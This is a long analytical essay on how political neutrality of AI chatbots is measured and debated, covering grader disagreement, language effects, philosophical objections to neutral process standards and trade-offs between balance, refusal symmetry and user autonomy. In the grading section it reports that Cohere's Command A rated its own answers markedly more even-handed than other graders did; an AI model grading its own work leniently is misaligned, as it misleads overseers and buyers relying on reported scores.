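The models also tended to support proposals as worded. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. The two proposals are politically opposed, so a model that supports both looks centrist. The requests may have encouraged this agreement. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral request asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a model that argues for the euro is doing what it was asked. A model that always agreed would be closest to whichever party agreed with the most proposals in the voter guides.

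The middle also differs between countries. In a similar study with American issues, all the models leaned towards the Democrats. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest this is because Sweden is generally further left than the United States, for instance on taxes and welfare. If so, an essay supporting generous public healthcare could count as centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States. The middle can shift within a country too. The Social Democrats have moved to the right on crime and defence, which changes their distance from a model even if its answers stay the same.

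The survey by Stray and colleagues instead set zero at equal approval, and by that measure Claude's default answers leaned liberal. That survey was American and tested partly different models, so it does not contradict the Swedish result. But a buyer who read only one of the two studies would form a quite different view of Claude depending on which one it was. The Swedish ratings are provisional, because the researchers have not finished checking them against human judgments.

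### Who grades

Changing the grader can change the verdict even when the answers stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues gave three models identical instructions for grading 2,419 of their mirrored pairs. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, while GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2% even-handed. An agency that required 90% would reject these answers if it used Gemini as the grader and accept them if it used GPT.

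The researchers read 12 of the 258 pairs that Gemini failed and GPT passed, and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some of them, the tested model had listed the arguments it was asked for and then rebutted each one. GPT passed these because both answers contained plenty of text. The sample is small, and the researchers' own reading is not an independent check. Anthropic found the same kind of disagreement between Claude and GPT as graders.

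A company's model may also grade its own answers leniently. The third grader, Cohere's Command A, rated its own pairs 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two graders did. It also seemed to apply the refusal scale backwards, since its scores fell when the others' rose. Gemini and GPT did not clearly favour their own answers. OMB lets vendors submit their own test results, and Hickok objects that the memorandum doesn't require an independent evaluation. The Cohere result supports her objection, because a vendor with a lenient grader could report a high score without cheating.

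Graders disagree even more about articles that no tester requested in pairs. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok and presented as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four models to rate the articles on 1,394 politicians in both encyclopedias. These are the percentages that each model called neutral:

| Grader | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
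|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% |

Claude rated most Wikipedia articles on politicians as biased, while DeepSeek rated only about one in ten that way. DeepSeek also rated a far larger share of Grokipedia articles as neutral than Claude did of Wikipedia articles. Yet all four graders, including Grok, rated Wikipedia as more neutral than Grokipedia. Vlahos and colleagues had based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, which could have favoured Wikipedia. When they regraded a sample without the definition, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, so the definition probably made little difference.

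Comparisons therefore seem to change less from one grader to another than percentages do. The three graders of the mirrored pairs also agreed on which topics were worst and which side got the better answers. A rule that several graders must find a model at least as even-handed as its rivals would depend less on the choice of grader than a rule that the model must score at least 95%. But the first rule would accept a biased model if all its rivals were equally biased.

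*NewsBench* uses a grader chosen for its agreement with experts on about 300 sample answers. That ties the score to human judgment, but someone still has to pick the experts.

### Which language

Most political bias tests are in English. OpenAI also began with American English, and said early results showed the same kinds of bias in other regions. But even when the same kinds of bias occur in every language, a model's political lean on a given topic can differ from one language to another.

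Amayuelas and colleagues measured such differences with what they call the neutral point. For each combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten texts in favour, ten against and ten written to a neutral request. They trained a program to tell the first two groups apart, then used it to locate the neutral texts between them. If a model's neutral texts on immigration in French resemble its arguments in favour more than its arguments against, its neutral point in French leans towards support. The researchers did not have to decide what a centrist text looks like, because the model's own arguments set both ends of the scale.

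They then calculated how much of the variation in these scores went with each factor:

| Source of variation | Share of systematic variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, including its interaction with topic | 62% | 7.4% |
| Topic alone | 26% | 3.1% |
| Model, including its interactions | 12% | 1.4% |
| Differences among the ten texts in each combination | – | 88.0% |

The choice of language therefore mattered about five times as much as the choice of model. No language leaned the same way on every topic. Compared with the average for each topic, neutral texts on immigration leaned towards support in French (+0.47) and towards opposition in English (−0.45). On climate change, the leanings reversed, with English at +0.28 and French at −0.15. A company therefore can't correct this by shifting all its French answers in one direction. The pattern was similar across models,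 so switching to another supplier would not remove it either.

The language effect may partly come from translation. The researchers translated each phrase only once per language, using Claude Opus 4.7, and a different translation might have given different results. To estimate this risk, they compared texts whose requests used different synonyms, such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16, changing the language by 0.28 and changing the model by 0.09. Translation would have to matter considerably more than a change of synonym to explain the whole language effect.

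The bottom row of the table is a reason not to test a model with a single question. Each of the ten texts was written in response to a differently worded request, and the researchers attribute the 88% to wording. They ruled out the models' randomness as an explanation by repeating the test with most of it switched off, which hardly changed the figure. But wording effects shared by all the models explain at most 45% of this variation, or about 40% of the total. The rest may come from individual models reacting differently to the same words, or from errors in placing single texts on the scale. Human readers agreed only moderately with the program's placement of single texts, and more closely with its averages for a whole topic.

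Language also affected how unevenly models treated mirrored requests. In all 16 languages, they hedged more when arguing against a position than for it, but the gap in English and German was about 1.6 times the average, and it was smallest in Swahili and Japanese. An English-only test would therefore overstate the average gap in hedging.

OMB says that agencies will sometimes need to compare a model's performance across languages, but does not say when. Some differences are harmless. Amayuelas and colleagues point out that a text about public transport in Portuguese may mention different institutions from one in Chinese. Differences in answers about immigration law are harder to justify this way in Montreal, where English and French speakers live under the same laws and may ask the same chatbot about them.

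## The argument that every process embeds substantive judgments

A tester who picks a language, a grader and a list of sides can change a model's score without changing the model. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue from choices like these that no rule about process can be neutral. Their argument has four steps:

1. A process standard must fix which questions are contested, which sides each question has, how much weight each side gets and who judges the answers.
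2. No way of fixing these things is independent of every political viewpoint.
3. A standard that depends on a contested judgment favours some viewpoint.
4. So no process standard is viewpoint-neutral.

Some critics go further and say that people should stop seeking neutrality. Iwasa, for instance, concludes that people should discuss which good to seek instead of how to be neutral.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. To compare Grokipedia with Wikipedia, Vlahos and colleagues had to give their graders an eight-part definition of neutrality, under which a neutral article presents all "significant" viewpoints and does not exaggerate "fringe" ones. Someone still has to decide whether support for banning abortion, with no exception to save the woman's life, is a significant viewpoint or a fringe one. The dispute is mainly over premises 2 and 3, and over what follows if the conclusion is true.

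### Versions of the argument

Fisher and colleagues give several reasons for calling political neutrality impossible in theory. Neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility, and so puts some viewpoints above others. The political centre is itself a position, and doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss abortion may help people who support the current law.

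The point about tolerance applies to every process standard, but the other two apply only to some. For example, a model that sets out the arguments for a ban and for legality neither takes the centre position nor stays silent.

Fisher and colleagues also consider neutrality technically unachievable for now. The people who select training data and rate answers have biases. A model's answers also vary at random, so even a model that is neutral on average can give a biased answer in a given conversation. That matters to the person who gets it, but random variation does not favour a side if it is equally likely to go either way.

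Iwasa relies on the legal scholar Michael Perry, who wrote that "there is no neutral justification for neutral political justification". Perry argues that on any real controversy, at least one conception of the good requires the community to stay neutral and at least one requires it to take a side. Anyone who defends neutrality has to reject the second kind. Iwasa adds that reducing the state's role to a minimum does not achieve neutrality either, because it favours libertarians. A company that says it is merely limiting its own role faces the same objection.

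In *Why We Can't All Just Get Along*, a 1996 essay in the religious magazine First Things, the literary scholar Stanley Fish argues that reasoning depends on first premises that evidence does not supply. He starts with Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which neither Adam nor Satan can remember being created. From the same evidence, Adam infers that someone made him and Satan infers that he made himself, because they start from different premises. Fish sees the same pattern in the abortion debate. One side starts from a God who gives life at conception, and the other starts from the best scientific opinion about when life begins, so they cannot even agree on what they are discussing.

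This exaggerates the gap. Many opponents of abortion argue from secular premises, and people on both sides can agree on what a bill says or whether a chatbot refused to write an essay. But in *The Trouble with Principle*, Fish extends the argument to fairness and impartiality in general. He holds that no position is neutral between the sides of a dispute, and that claiming to occupy one is a political move. On the view Fish attacks, as *Nobody's neutral* (Griffiths 2000) illustrates it, a radical feminist and a conservative Southern Baptist are both supposed to accept arguments about public policy that appeal to fairness.

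Another version of the argument predicts which side will benefit. Companies commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that these goals correlate strongly with liberal moral principles, while other moral frameworks have priorities that companies do not explicitly train for. Honesty can also shift a model leftwards, for instance when it states the scientific consensus on climate change. Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that any judgment of bias presupposes a baseline. A model that constantly invokes rights, inclusion and tolerance may reflect the norms of universities and technology companies, and calling it unbiased would make one morality the standard for judging all others.

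However, "inevitability" is too strong. OpenAI trains its models to be honest and harmless, yet in the survey by Stray and colleagues, changing GPT-5.4's instructions removed most of its liberal lean. Equal approval is only one measure, but the result shows that a model trained with these goals can still vary widely in its political behaviour.

### Search engines as a precedent

Lawyers and philosophers had a similar dispute about search engines. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, traces it to Foundem, a British price-comparison site that Adam and Shivaun Raff founded in 2005. In June 2006 Google changed its ranking algorithm, and Foundem fell from the top three results to positions in the 70s, although it stayed near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine. The Raffs began a campaign for "search neutrality", and the EU eventually fined Google €2.42 billion for unfairly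 favouring its own shopping service.

It was less clear what a neutral search engine would be. In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, Grimmelmann (2010) found eight meanings of the term and concluded that none would lead to sensible regulation. In a 2011 blog post with the same title, he explained why some of them fail. Treating all websites equally is incoherent, because people use search engines to separate useful sites from useless ones. Maximizing relevance is too vague for a regulator to enforce. A rule that search engines must return only "good" results would dictate what people may see.

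A chatbot that treated every claim about abortion equally would be as useless as a search engine that ranked nothing. Grimmelmann also denies, in a passage that Phillips-Brown quotes, that steering users towards views they disagree with is a form of neutrality. Anyone who defends exposure diversity therefore needs a different reason for it, such as better public debate. But the failure of eight definitions of neutrality does not prove that every definition would fail.

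Phillips-Brown offers a more general argument. On his definition, a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in how it produces its results. A search engine's aim is relevance, so it is neutral only if nothing but relevance affects the ranking. But relevance has several dimensions. A search for "hurricane" might return a detailed page on how hurricanes form that discusses a little-known storm, and a brief page about Hurricane Katrina. The first is more informative, but the second covers a more prominent example.

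Suppose the detailed page scores 0.9 for information and 0.4 for prominence, and the brief one scores 0.5 and 0.8. If information has weight w and prominence 1 − w, the detailed page ranks higher only when w is above 0.5. Relevance does not determine w, so the company has to choose it for some other reason, and the search engine is therefore not neutral. Similarly, the aim of fairness does not determine whether an answer on abortion should explain two positions thoroughly or six positions briefly.

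The user's purpose sometimes determines the weights, as when a woman wants to know the legal limit on abortion in her state, but not always. Phillips-Brown gives the example of a child who is curious about hurricanes and has no particular facts in mind. Many people presumably ask about abortion out of the same general curiosity.

Choosing at random does not help either. In another of his examples, a newspaper has room to interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws from all six candidates, each has a 1/6 chance, but the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it first draws a party, each party has a 1/2 chance, but each Democrat has a 1/4 chance and each Republican only 1/8. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both. A chatbot would have the same problem if it picked its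 opening argument at random from three versions of a ban and one version of legality.

Phillips-Brown infers that neutrality is impossible for search engines and for many, if not most, of the algorithms that affect people's lives. But he limits this result by distinguishing two ways an outside value can affect a ranking. It can *override* relevance, putting a less relevant page above a more relevant one, as the EU accused Google of doing. Or it can *supplement* relevance, deciding the order of two pages when neither is more relevant overall. Only supplementing is unavoidable, so Google could have stopped favouring its own products without first finding a perfect definition of relevance.

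### Agreement for different reasons

According to premise 2, no way of fixing a standard is independent of every political viewpoint. A defender of process standards can grant this and reply that people with opposed viewpoints may accept the same rule for their own reasons, without adopting one another's outlook. For example, a rule might require a chatbot to write equally good essays for and against a ban on abortion. An opponent of abortion might accept it because she thinks journalists rarely give her side a proper hearing. A supporter of abortion rights might accept it because he expects his arguments to win. Someone with no firm view might accept it because they distrust the company's judgment.

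Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus, and the survey by Stray and colleagues suggests it is possible in practice. The best responses on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech scored about 0.70 with both sides. Agreement was harder to reach on abortion and healthcare. But these scores are for single answers, and people who like an answer might still object to the rule that produced it.

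Iwasa responds that a consensus of this kind is not neutral either, since it privileges people whose main beliefs are the shared principles over everyone else. He is right that the consensus leaves some people out, but his response changes premise 2 from a claim about where a rule comes from to a claim that no rule is acceptable from every viewpoint. The new claim is almost certainly true, since somebody will object to any rule. A survey can measure how many people object, and to which part. Probably few people would mind equal length for the two essays, and many more would dispute the list of positions that deserve an essay.

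Stray and colleagues also appeal to Rawls's veil of ignorance, which has people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Someone who did not know whether she would support or oppose legal abortion would have no reason to choose a rule that favours either side. That is a good argument against openly partisan rules, but it does not determine the weights. As Neuman points out, the economist John Harsanyi used a similar device and reached a different result from Rawls, because the outcome depends on how the person choosing handles risk.

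The same difficulty arises with approval scores. Suppose 70% of people in a country support legal abortion, and one way of answering earns an approval of 0.80 from supporters and 0.50 from opponents, while another earns 0.65 from each. A person who is equally likely to be anyone in the country can expect an approval of 0.71 from the first (0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50) and 0.65 from the second. She would choose the first to get the best average, or the second to avoid the worst outcome. Behind the veil, she doesn't know which side she is on, but she still has to decide how much a minority's dissatisfaction matters.

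### Resting on a value and favouring a side

The third premise infers whom a rule helps from what the rule rests on, but a rule can rest on a substantive judgment without favouring one side. A court that hears both parties relies on the belief that judges decide better when they do. Some people reject that belief, but the rule does not favour either party. *Teaching political philosophy and academic neutrality* makes a similar distinction, arguing that university lecturers should be impartial but need not be neutral. A lecturer could tell her students that she opposes a ban on abortion and still mark essays on both sides by the same criteria.

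There is a simple test for this kind of impartiality. Let S(y) be the score that a standard gives to an answer y, and let y′ be the same answer with the two sides exchanged. The standard treats the sides alike if, for every answer,

S(y) = S(y′)

Suppose a standard deducts a point for every extra word an answer gives one side. An answer about abortion with 120 words for a ban and 80 for legality loses 40 points, and so does one with the numbers reversed. The standard assumes that both sides deserve a hearing, but it gives neither an advantage in the score. By contrast, a standard that required every answer to mention the dangers of illegal abortions, with no matching requirement for the other side, would fail the test.

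Critics can reply that the test covers only the listed sides, so an answer that leaves out a twelve-week limit can get a perfect score before and after the exchange.

A rule can also pass the test and still suit one side's way of arguing. Fish cites the law professor Stephen Carter, who says that liberal thought cannot treat as factual the question of whether a Jehovah's Witness can achieve salvation after a blood transfusion. Similarly, a grader who rewards statistics and expert testimony will give low marks to an essay that opposes abortion on the authority of scripture. The grader would mark down an essay that defends legal abortion on religious grounds just as severely, but such essays may be less common. Some participants in the survey by Stray and colleagues made a related complaint that answers applying cost-benefit analysis to moral problems were dehumanizing.

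A company can reduce this bias by requiring the model to make each case the way its defenders would, as Anthropic's prompt does. The grader then has to judge a religious argument by how well it represents its tradition, which is harder than counting statistics but possible.

A further problem comes from Phillips-Brown, who calls a system globally neutral if no outside values affect its results, and locally neutral if no outside values of one particular kind do. A search engine can be locally neutral about politics, because its makers can choose all its weights for non-political reasons. Suppose they give a lot of weight to prominence, and a small party, the P Party, struggles to get noticed. Its pages will rank low, which makes it even harder to notice. Nobody meant to harm the P Party, but it has a fair complaint, since the makers could just as well have given prominence less weight.

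He compares this with a Q Party whose pages are less relevant however the makers weight the dimensions. The Q Party also ranks low, but it has no such complaint, because its low rank does not depend on an arbitrary choice.

This comparison suggests a better version of premise 3: a standard treats a viewpoint unfairly if another, equally well justified setting would have treated it better. Supporters of a moral position that narrowly misses a chatbot's popularity cutoff can reasonably ask why the cutoff is not a little lower. People who believe that abortion causes breast cancer cannot make the same complaint about a chatbot that corrects them, because no reasonable way of weighing the studies supports the claim. Under this version, the fact that someone disputes a judgment behind a standard is no longer enough to show that the standard favours anyone.

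### Imperfect neutrality and incoherence

Even if no process standard is fully neutral, such standards can still be meaningful. A model that refuses 8% of requests on one side of the abortion debate and 2% on the other is less neutral than one that refuses 3% and 2%, and we can tell this without a perfectly neutral model to compare them with. Fisher and colleagues accept this too, since they go on to look for ways to approximate neutrality.

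Even Fish thinks people can make practical judgments without perfectly objective standards. He writes in *Postmodern warfare* that the absence of such standards "doesn't take anything away from us", because people have always managed without them. If he is right, an AI company can compare two essays, notice that one is lazy and fix it without first refuting his argument.

A sceptic might still ask what the philosopher Louise Antony asked about bias in human knowledge: if it is everywhere and nobody can remove it, what are we complaining about? Phillips-Brown answers with his distinction between overriding and supplementing. Some outside value has to decide between two equally relevant pages, so it makes no sense to complain that one did, but people can sensibly complain about which value it was, or about any value that overrode relevance. Suppose that a chatbot lists positions on abortion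 alphabetically because it has to list them in some order. A user could suggest a better order but could hardly call the company corrupt. The complaint would be much more serious if the chatbot left out a position because an advertiser disliked it.

The critics' best reply is that comparing degrees of neutrality requires a single scale, and neutrality may not have one. Suppose chatbot X has a refusal gap of 1 point and presents 30% of the main positions on abortion, while chatbot Y has a gap of 4 points and presents 60%. Which is closer to neutral depends on how much weight each measure gets, so the problem of choosing weights returns. Phillips-Brown makes the same point about two basketball players, one a better dribbler and the other a better shooter.

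But some comparisons hold whatever the weights. A chatbot Z that has a gap of 6 points and presents 20% of the positions does worse than X and Y on both measures. Phillips-Brown likewise judges LeBron James better than himself at basketball. So neutrality can be a matter of degree even if some pairs of models have no correct order. A league table that ranked every model would hide the fact that some pairs have no correct order, but a report that a new model had got worse on every measure would be meaningful.

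### A person who thinks the other side should not be heard

The argument is strongest when someone objects to hearing both sides at all. Suppose Paul believes that abortion is the killing of a child. He thinks it is wrong for a chatbot to explain the case for legal abortion, as it would be to explain the case for murdering a neighbour. Clara believes that banning abortion would deny women a basic right, and she objects just as strongly to a chatbot that explains the case for a ban.

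Fish thinks Paul's attitude is the proper one for a religious believer. In his view, someone who is certain of a religious truth should want to shut down the marketplace of ideas rather than ask for a place in it. Liberal neutrality cannot accommodate this, because it rests on the judgment that public debate needs protection from people who put a truth above open discussion. Fish quotes the political theorist Willmoore Kendall, who argued that a society which treats every question as open can only tell such a person, "You cannot enter into our discussions." First Things' *The Trouble With Principle*, a review of Fish's later book, quotes Fish on the resulting dilemma: admitting such doctrines may end the conversation, but excluding them seems to involve the kind of authority that liberals condemn.

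Objections like Clara's also come from the left, and on issues other than abortion. In *'The case for neutrality as academic freedom': a response*, Standring discusses whether a European association of political scientists should take a stance on violence in Palestine. He argues that political neutrality in the face of injustice maintains the status quo, and opens with a saying attributed to Desmond Tutu that a mouse with an elephant's foot on its tail will not appreciate anyone's neutrality.

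Many believers reject Fish's account of them. In a letter to First Things (1996), one reader replied that Fish wants to persuade religious people that they cannot accept equal rights and free speech. The reader warned that if Fish were right, other Americans would have an excuse for refusing to tolerate them. So there may be far fewer people like Paul than Fish implies, but some exist, and a standard presented as neutral towards everyone has to deal with them.

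Parents have raised similar objections in American courts. Bob and Alice Mozert, evangelical Christians in Tennessee, objected to a series of schoolbooks that their children had to read. According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education*, they and other parents thought the books' discussions of evolution, magic and women with successful careers violated their religious beliefs. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1987, reasoning that reading about an idea does not commit a child to believing it. But the Mozerts considered the reading itself harmful. The legal scholar Nomi Stolzenberg calls this a paradox of liberal education in the subtitle of her article about the case, *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out*.

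The Supreme Court took a different view in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). Parents in Maryland wanted to withdraw their young children from lessons with storybooks about gender identity and sexual orientation. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court sides with parents who objected to kids' books*, the Court held six to three that a government burdens parents' religious exercise when it makes their children take part in instruction that violates the family's beliefs. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that mere exposure to contrary beliefs does not violate anyone's religious freedom, Religion News Service reports. The justices thus disagreed about whether exposure to other views is a neutral starting point or a burden that needs a justification.

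The parents in Maryland asked to have their own children excused from the books, which other families could go on using. A chatbot can similarly give Paul only the case against abortion if he asks for that, and give Clara only the side she asks for. A standard that required opposing arguments in every answer would needlessly burden both of them.

But Paul's view is also about what other people should read. He thinks no chatbot should explain the case for legal abortion to anyone. The company can't act on that view without giving up its rule, which would wrong Clara. Treating neutrality itself as a contested question doesn't solve the problem either. The model could explain Paul's reasons for silence alongside the reasons for open discussion, and it should do so if someone asks, but it would then be presenting several positions again, which is what he objects to. However many questions the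 model opens to discussion, it has to act on some answer about whether to discuss them.

A standard can therefore be neutral between Paul and Clara without being neutral between them and the people who want to read both sides. An AI that follows it can treat their positions on abortion alike, write equally well for each of them and refuse both demands for silence. But refusing those demands means siding with the people who want to read the arguments. An honest company would tell Paul that it takes no side on abortion but does take one on whether adults may read the arguments.

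Fish would say that this concedes the point, since the company has rejected what Paul cares about most. He would be right about the rejection, and calling the rule neutral will not console Paul. But Paul may still accept the rule as a truce, because without it the company might side with Clara.

### The argument that survives

Two versions of the argument survive these replies. One is global: no standard is neutral between people who accept its basic values and people who reject them. This is true of every rule for shared life, from traffic laws to elections, and so it cannot be a special objection to rules for AI. The other is narrower and more useful:

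1. A process standard must fix the questions, sides, weights and judges.
2. For some of these settings, several choices are equally defensible, and they help different viewpoints.
3. People whose viewpoint would have done better under an equally defensible choice have a reasonable complaint.
4. So a company cannot answer every complaint of political bias by showing that it followed its process.

This is close to Phillips-Brown's verdict that neutrality is a "false ideal" and a "faulty shield". He means that it is not worth pursuing for its own sake, and that a company accused of wrongdoing does not clear itself by calling its system neutral. The second point is well supported. If supporters of a twelve-week limit ask why the model never mentions their position, the company does not answer them by saying that it treats both sides equally. The first point is no objection to people who, like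 Stray and colleagues, value neutrality as a way to keep the trust of both sides.

A process standard can treat both sides of the abortion debate alike while relying on a value that some people reject, so not every such standard favours one side. Nor are these standards incoherent. Iwasa advises people to discuss which good to seek, but that discussion cannot replace process standards, because people who disagree about abortion still have to decide how a chatbot they share should answer in the meantime.

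## How the criteria conflict with one another

Even if a company could define and defend each of the four criteria, it might find that no model can meet them all. Two criteria conflict logically if no possible policy satisfies both. They conflict practically if some policy would, but people's opinions, the length of an answer or the weaknesses of current models make it hard to achieve. Much depends on how strictly the company reads each criterion:

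| Pair | Conflict | Example from the abortion requests |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and refusal symmetry | None for refusals, but practical if symmetry also covers quality | Two essays written with equal care may win unequal approval |
| Balance and exposure diversity | Practical | A third position takes space from the other two and may displease both sides |
| Balance and autonomy | Logical if every answer must be balanced and autonomy means doing what the user asks | A user wants only the case for a ban |
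| Refusal symmetry and exposure diversity | None, but a model can meet one and fail the other completely | A model declines every request about abortion |
| Refusal symmetry and autonomy | Logical if symmetry means identical answers for all users, autonomy means doing what they ask, and they want different things | Two voters ask whom to vote for |
| Exposure diversity and autonomy | Logical if every answer must include the main positions and autonomy means doing what the user asks | A user wants an essay without counterarguments |

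All three logical conflicts depend on reading autonomy as compliance. They disappear if we read it as consent, because a model that openly adds a counterargument is not influencing anyone in secret.

### Deriving the conflicts

A model that declines every request about abortion is symmetric, but it covers none of the positions people hold. A model can also have broad coverage without being symmetric, for example if it describes seven positions when asked whether abortion should be legal, but agrees to write an essay against a ban and not one for it. Meeting one criterion therefore doesn't guarantee meeting the other, but a model can meet both by describing the main positions and writing both essays.

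Symmetric refusals treat left and right alike but can narrow the range of views a model will argue for. Most of the models tested for *POW*, for example, would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions of the left or the right. The same models were not symmetric on liberal positions, since most would argue for strongly left-liberal views but not for liberal views that were economically right-wing.

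Symmetry also leaves open whether a persuasive essay should mention the other side. It requires only that a model add the opposing case at the same rate to essays for a ban and essays for legality, so a model that always adds it and one that never does both satisfy symmetry. A company has to decide on other grounds. Exposure diversity favours always adding the opposing case, while compliance favours adding it only when the user wants it.

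Suppose a user asks for the strongest case for a ban and says, "Leave out the other side." If every answer must include the main positions, the model has to mention the case for legality, but a standard that requires compliance with the request forbids it. No answer can both include and omit an argument, so better technology won't remove this conflict. A rule that every answer must be balanced conflicts with the request for the same reason. OpenAI's definition of asymmetric coverage avoids the problem by exempting requests for a one-sided explanation.

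Personalization produces a similar contradiction. In the notation used earlier, π(r, u) is the model's response to request r from user u. A rule of identical answers requires π(r, u) = π(r, v) for any two users u and v. A rule of fitted answers requires π(r, u) to be the answer that suits u best. If different answers to the same question suit Ana and another voter best, no policy can satisfy both rules. A policy can satisfy both only when the same answer suits everyone best, as when users ask for the date of the election.

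This conflict arises only when the model uses stored memories or guesses about the user, because anything Ana types into her question is part of r. If she writes "I care most about childcare" and another voter writes "I care most about taxes", they have made different requests, so the model can answer them differently even under a rule of identical answers. In the Princeton audit of ChatGPT, such memories and guesses had only a small average effect on slant.

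Balance and diversity conflict when an extra position annoys people on both sides. Suppose an answer that presents two positions, a ban and legality, earns approval of 0.66 from one side and 0.62 from the other. Adding a third position, that each state should decide, lowers these scores to 0.60 and 0.57. If these are the three main positions, coverage rises from 2/3 to 3/3, but both sides prefer the shorter answer, so the longer one fails the equal-approval test of Stray and colleagues. This conflict is practical, because it would disappear if people liked the third position better.

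Balance and symmetry can conflict because equal effort doesn't guarantee equal approval. If a model puts equal effort into essays for both sides of the abortion debate but readers find one less convincing, equal approval would require extra work on that essay. On average, there was little sign of this problem in the survey by Stray and colleagues, where each side approved about equally of arguments for its own view.

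### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques that developers could use to approximate neutrality, and accept that each has costs. They judge the techniques on five characteristics:

- utility, or giving helpful and actionable information
- safety, or avoiding harm to the user and others
- clarity, or being transparent and easy to interpret
- fairness, or treating all viewpoints impartially
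- user agency, or leaving users in control of what information they get

In their definitions, M(x) is the model's output for request x, y* is a direct answer, and dist measures the difference in meaning between two texts. The reasonable viewpoints are y₁ to yₘ. K and L are different pieces of background information about the user or topic. A user Uⱼ has leaning j, and a model Mⱼ shares it. The descriptions b(i) and B(i) tell users about a bias i in one answer or in a whole system, and k is a threshold that someone has to choose. These are Fisher and colleagues' ratings:

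| Technique | What it involves | Formal definition | Utility | Safety | Clarity | Fairness | User agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | M(x) = ∅ | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Avoidance | Saying something related without answering | dist(M(x), {y*}) > k | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
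| Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Uniform neutrality | Answering alike whatever the user or topic | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reflective neutrality | Giving each user a model that shares their leaning | For every Uⱼ, use Mⱼ | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| System transparency | Publishing a description of the model's biases | Mᵢ with B(i) | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
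| Neutrality through diversity | Having many models with different biases | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

No technique meets all five criteria. None is rated both safe and respectful of user agency, and none combines clarity, fairness and user agency. In the previous section's voter example, giving every user the same answer is uniform neutrality, and fitting the answer to the user is reflective neutrality. The two techniques are rated differently on safety, fairness and user agency.

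Some of these ratings are debatable. Avoidance gets a yes for utility, but a pancake recipe would satisfy its formula as a reply to a question about abortion, because the recipe is far enough in meaning from any direct answer. Uniform neutrality gets a yes for fairness, but a model that tells every user that abortion should be legal would meet that standard, because it treats all users alike. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform system can still give biased answers.

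They also suggest choosing a technique by the type of request, and give an example decision tree. The tree separates requests for information from requests for opinions, then branches on whether the user has demanded a particular viewpoint and whether a balanced overview is feasible. "Should abortion be legal?" leads to reasonable pluralism, while "Write the strongest case for banning it" leads to a labelled one-sided answer. The model avoids "Who is the best president?" because there are too many possible answers for an overview. Using a different technique for each kind of request prevents some conflicts, but the tree still depends on a list of contested questions.

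Fisher and colleagues used this tree to test models that companies have since replaced, so the results are mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it on 20.8% and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so on 8.1%. Under the tree, a model should directly answer questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several perspectives on 68.8% of them and avoided another 16.7%. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with it on only 75% of a small sample.

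### How large the conflicts are in practice

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety scored newer models on several measures at once for *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They matched 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as "Pro-Choice" with "Pro-Life", and asked models to argue that each was good, bad, right or wrong. A grader compared the rhetoric of the two answers and separately rated how helpful each answer was. The researchers also ran Anthropic's paired-prompt test. Qwen3-14B is a small model from Alibaba, which they trained to improve both rhetorical symmetry and helpfulness:

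| Model | Rhetorical symmetry | Helpfulness | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% | 37% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% | 37% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% | 42% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% | 27% | 7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% | 30% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% | 39% | 4% |
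| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% | 43% | 0% |

Among the five commercial models, DeepSeek scored highest for helpfulness and mentioned opposing perspectives least often, while Claude scored lowest and mentioned them most often. This fits the conflict between compliance and exposure diversity. But part of the difference comes from the scoring method, because the helpfulness grader gives lower scores to answers that present both sides without a resolution. Five models are also too few to establish a pattern.

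The trade-off was clearer when the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public system prompt on even-handedness. Its rhetorical symmetry rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, mainly because some answers went from fully to partially helpful.

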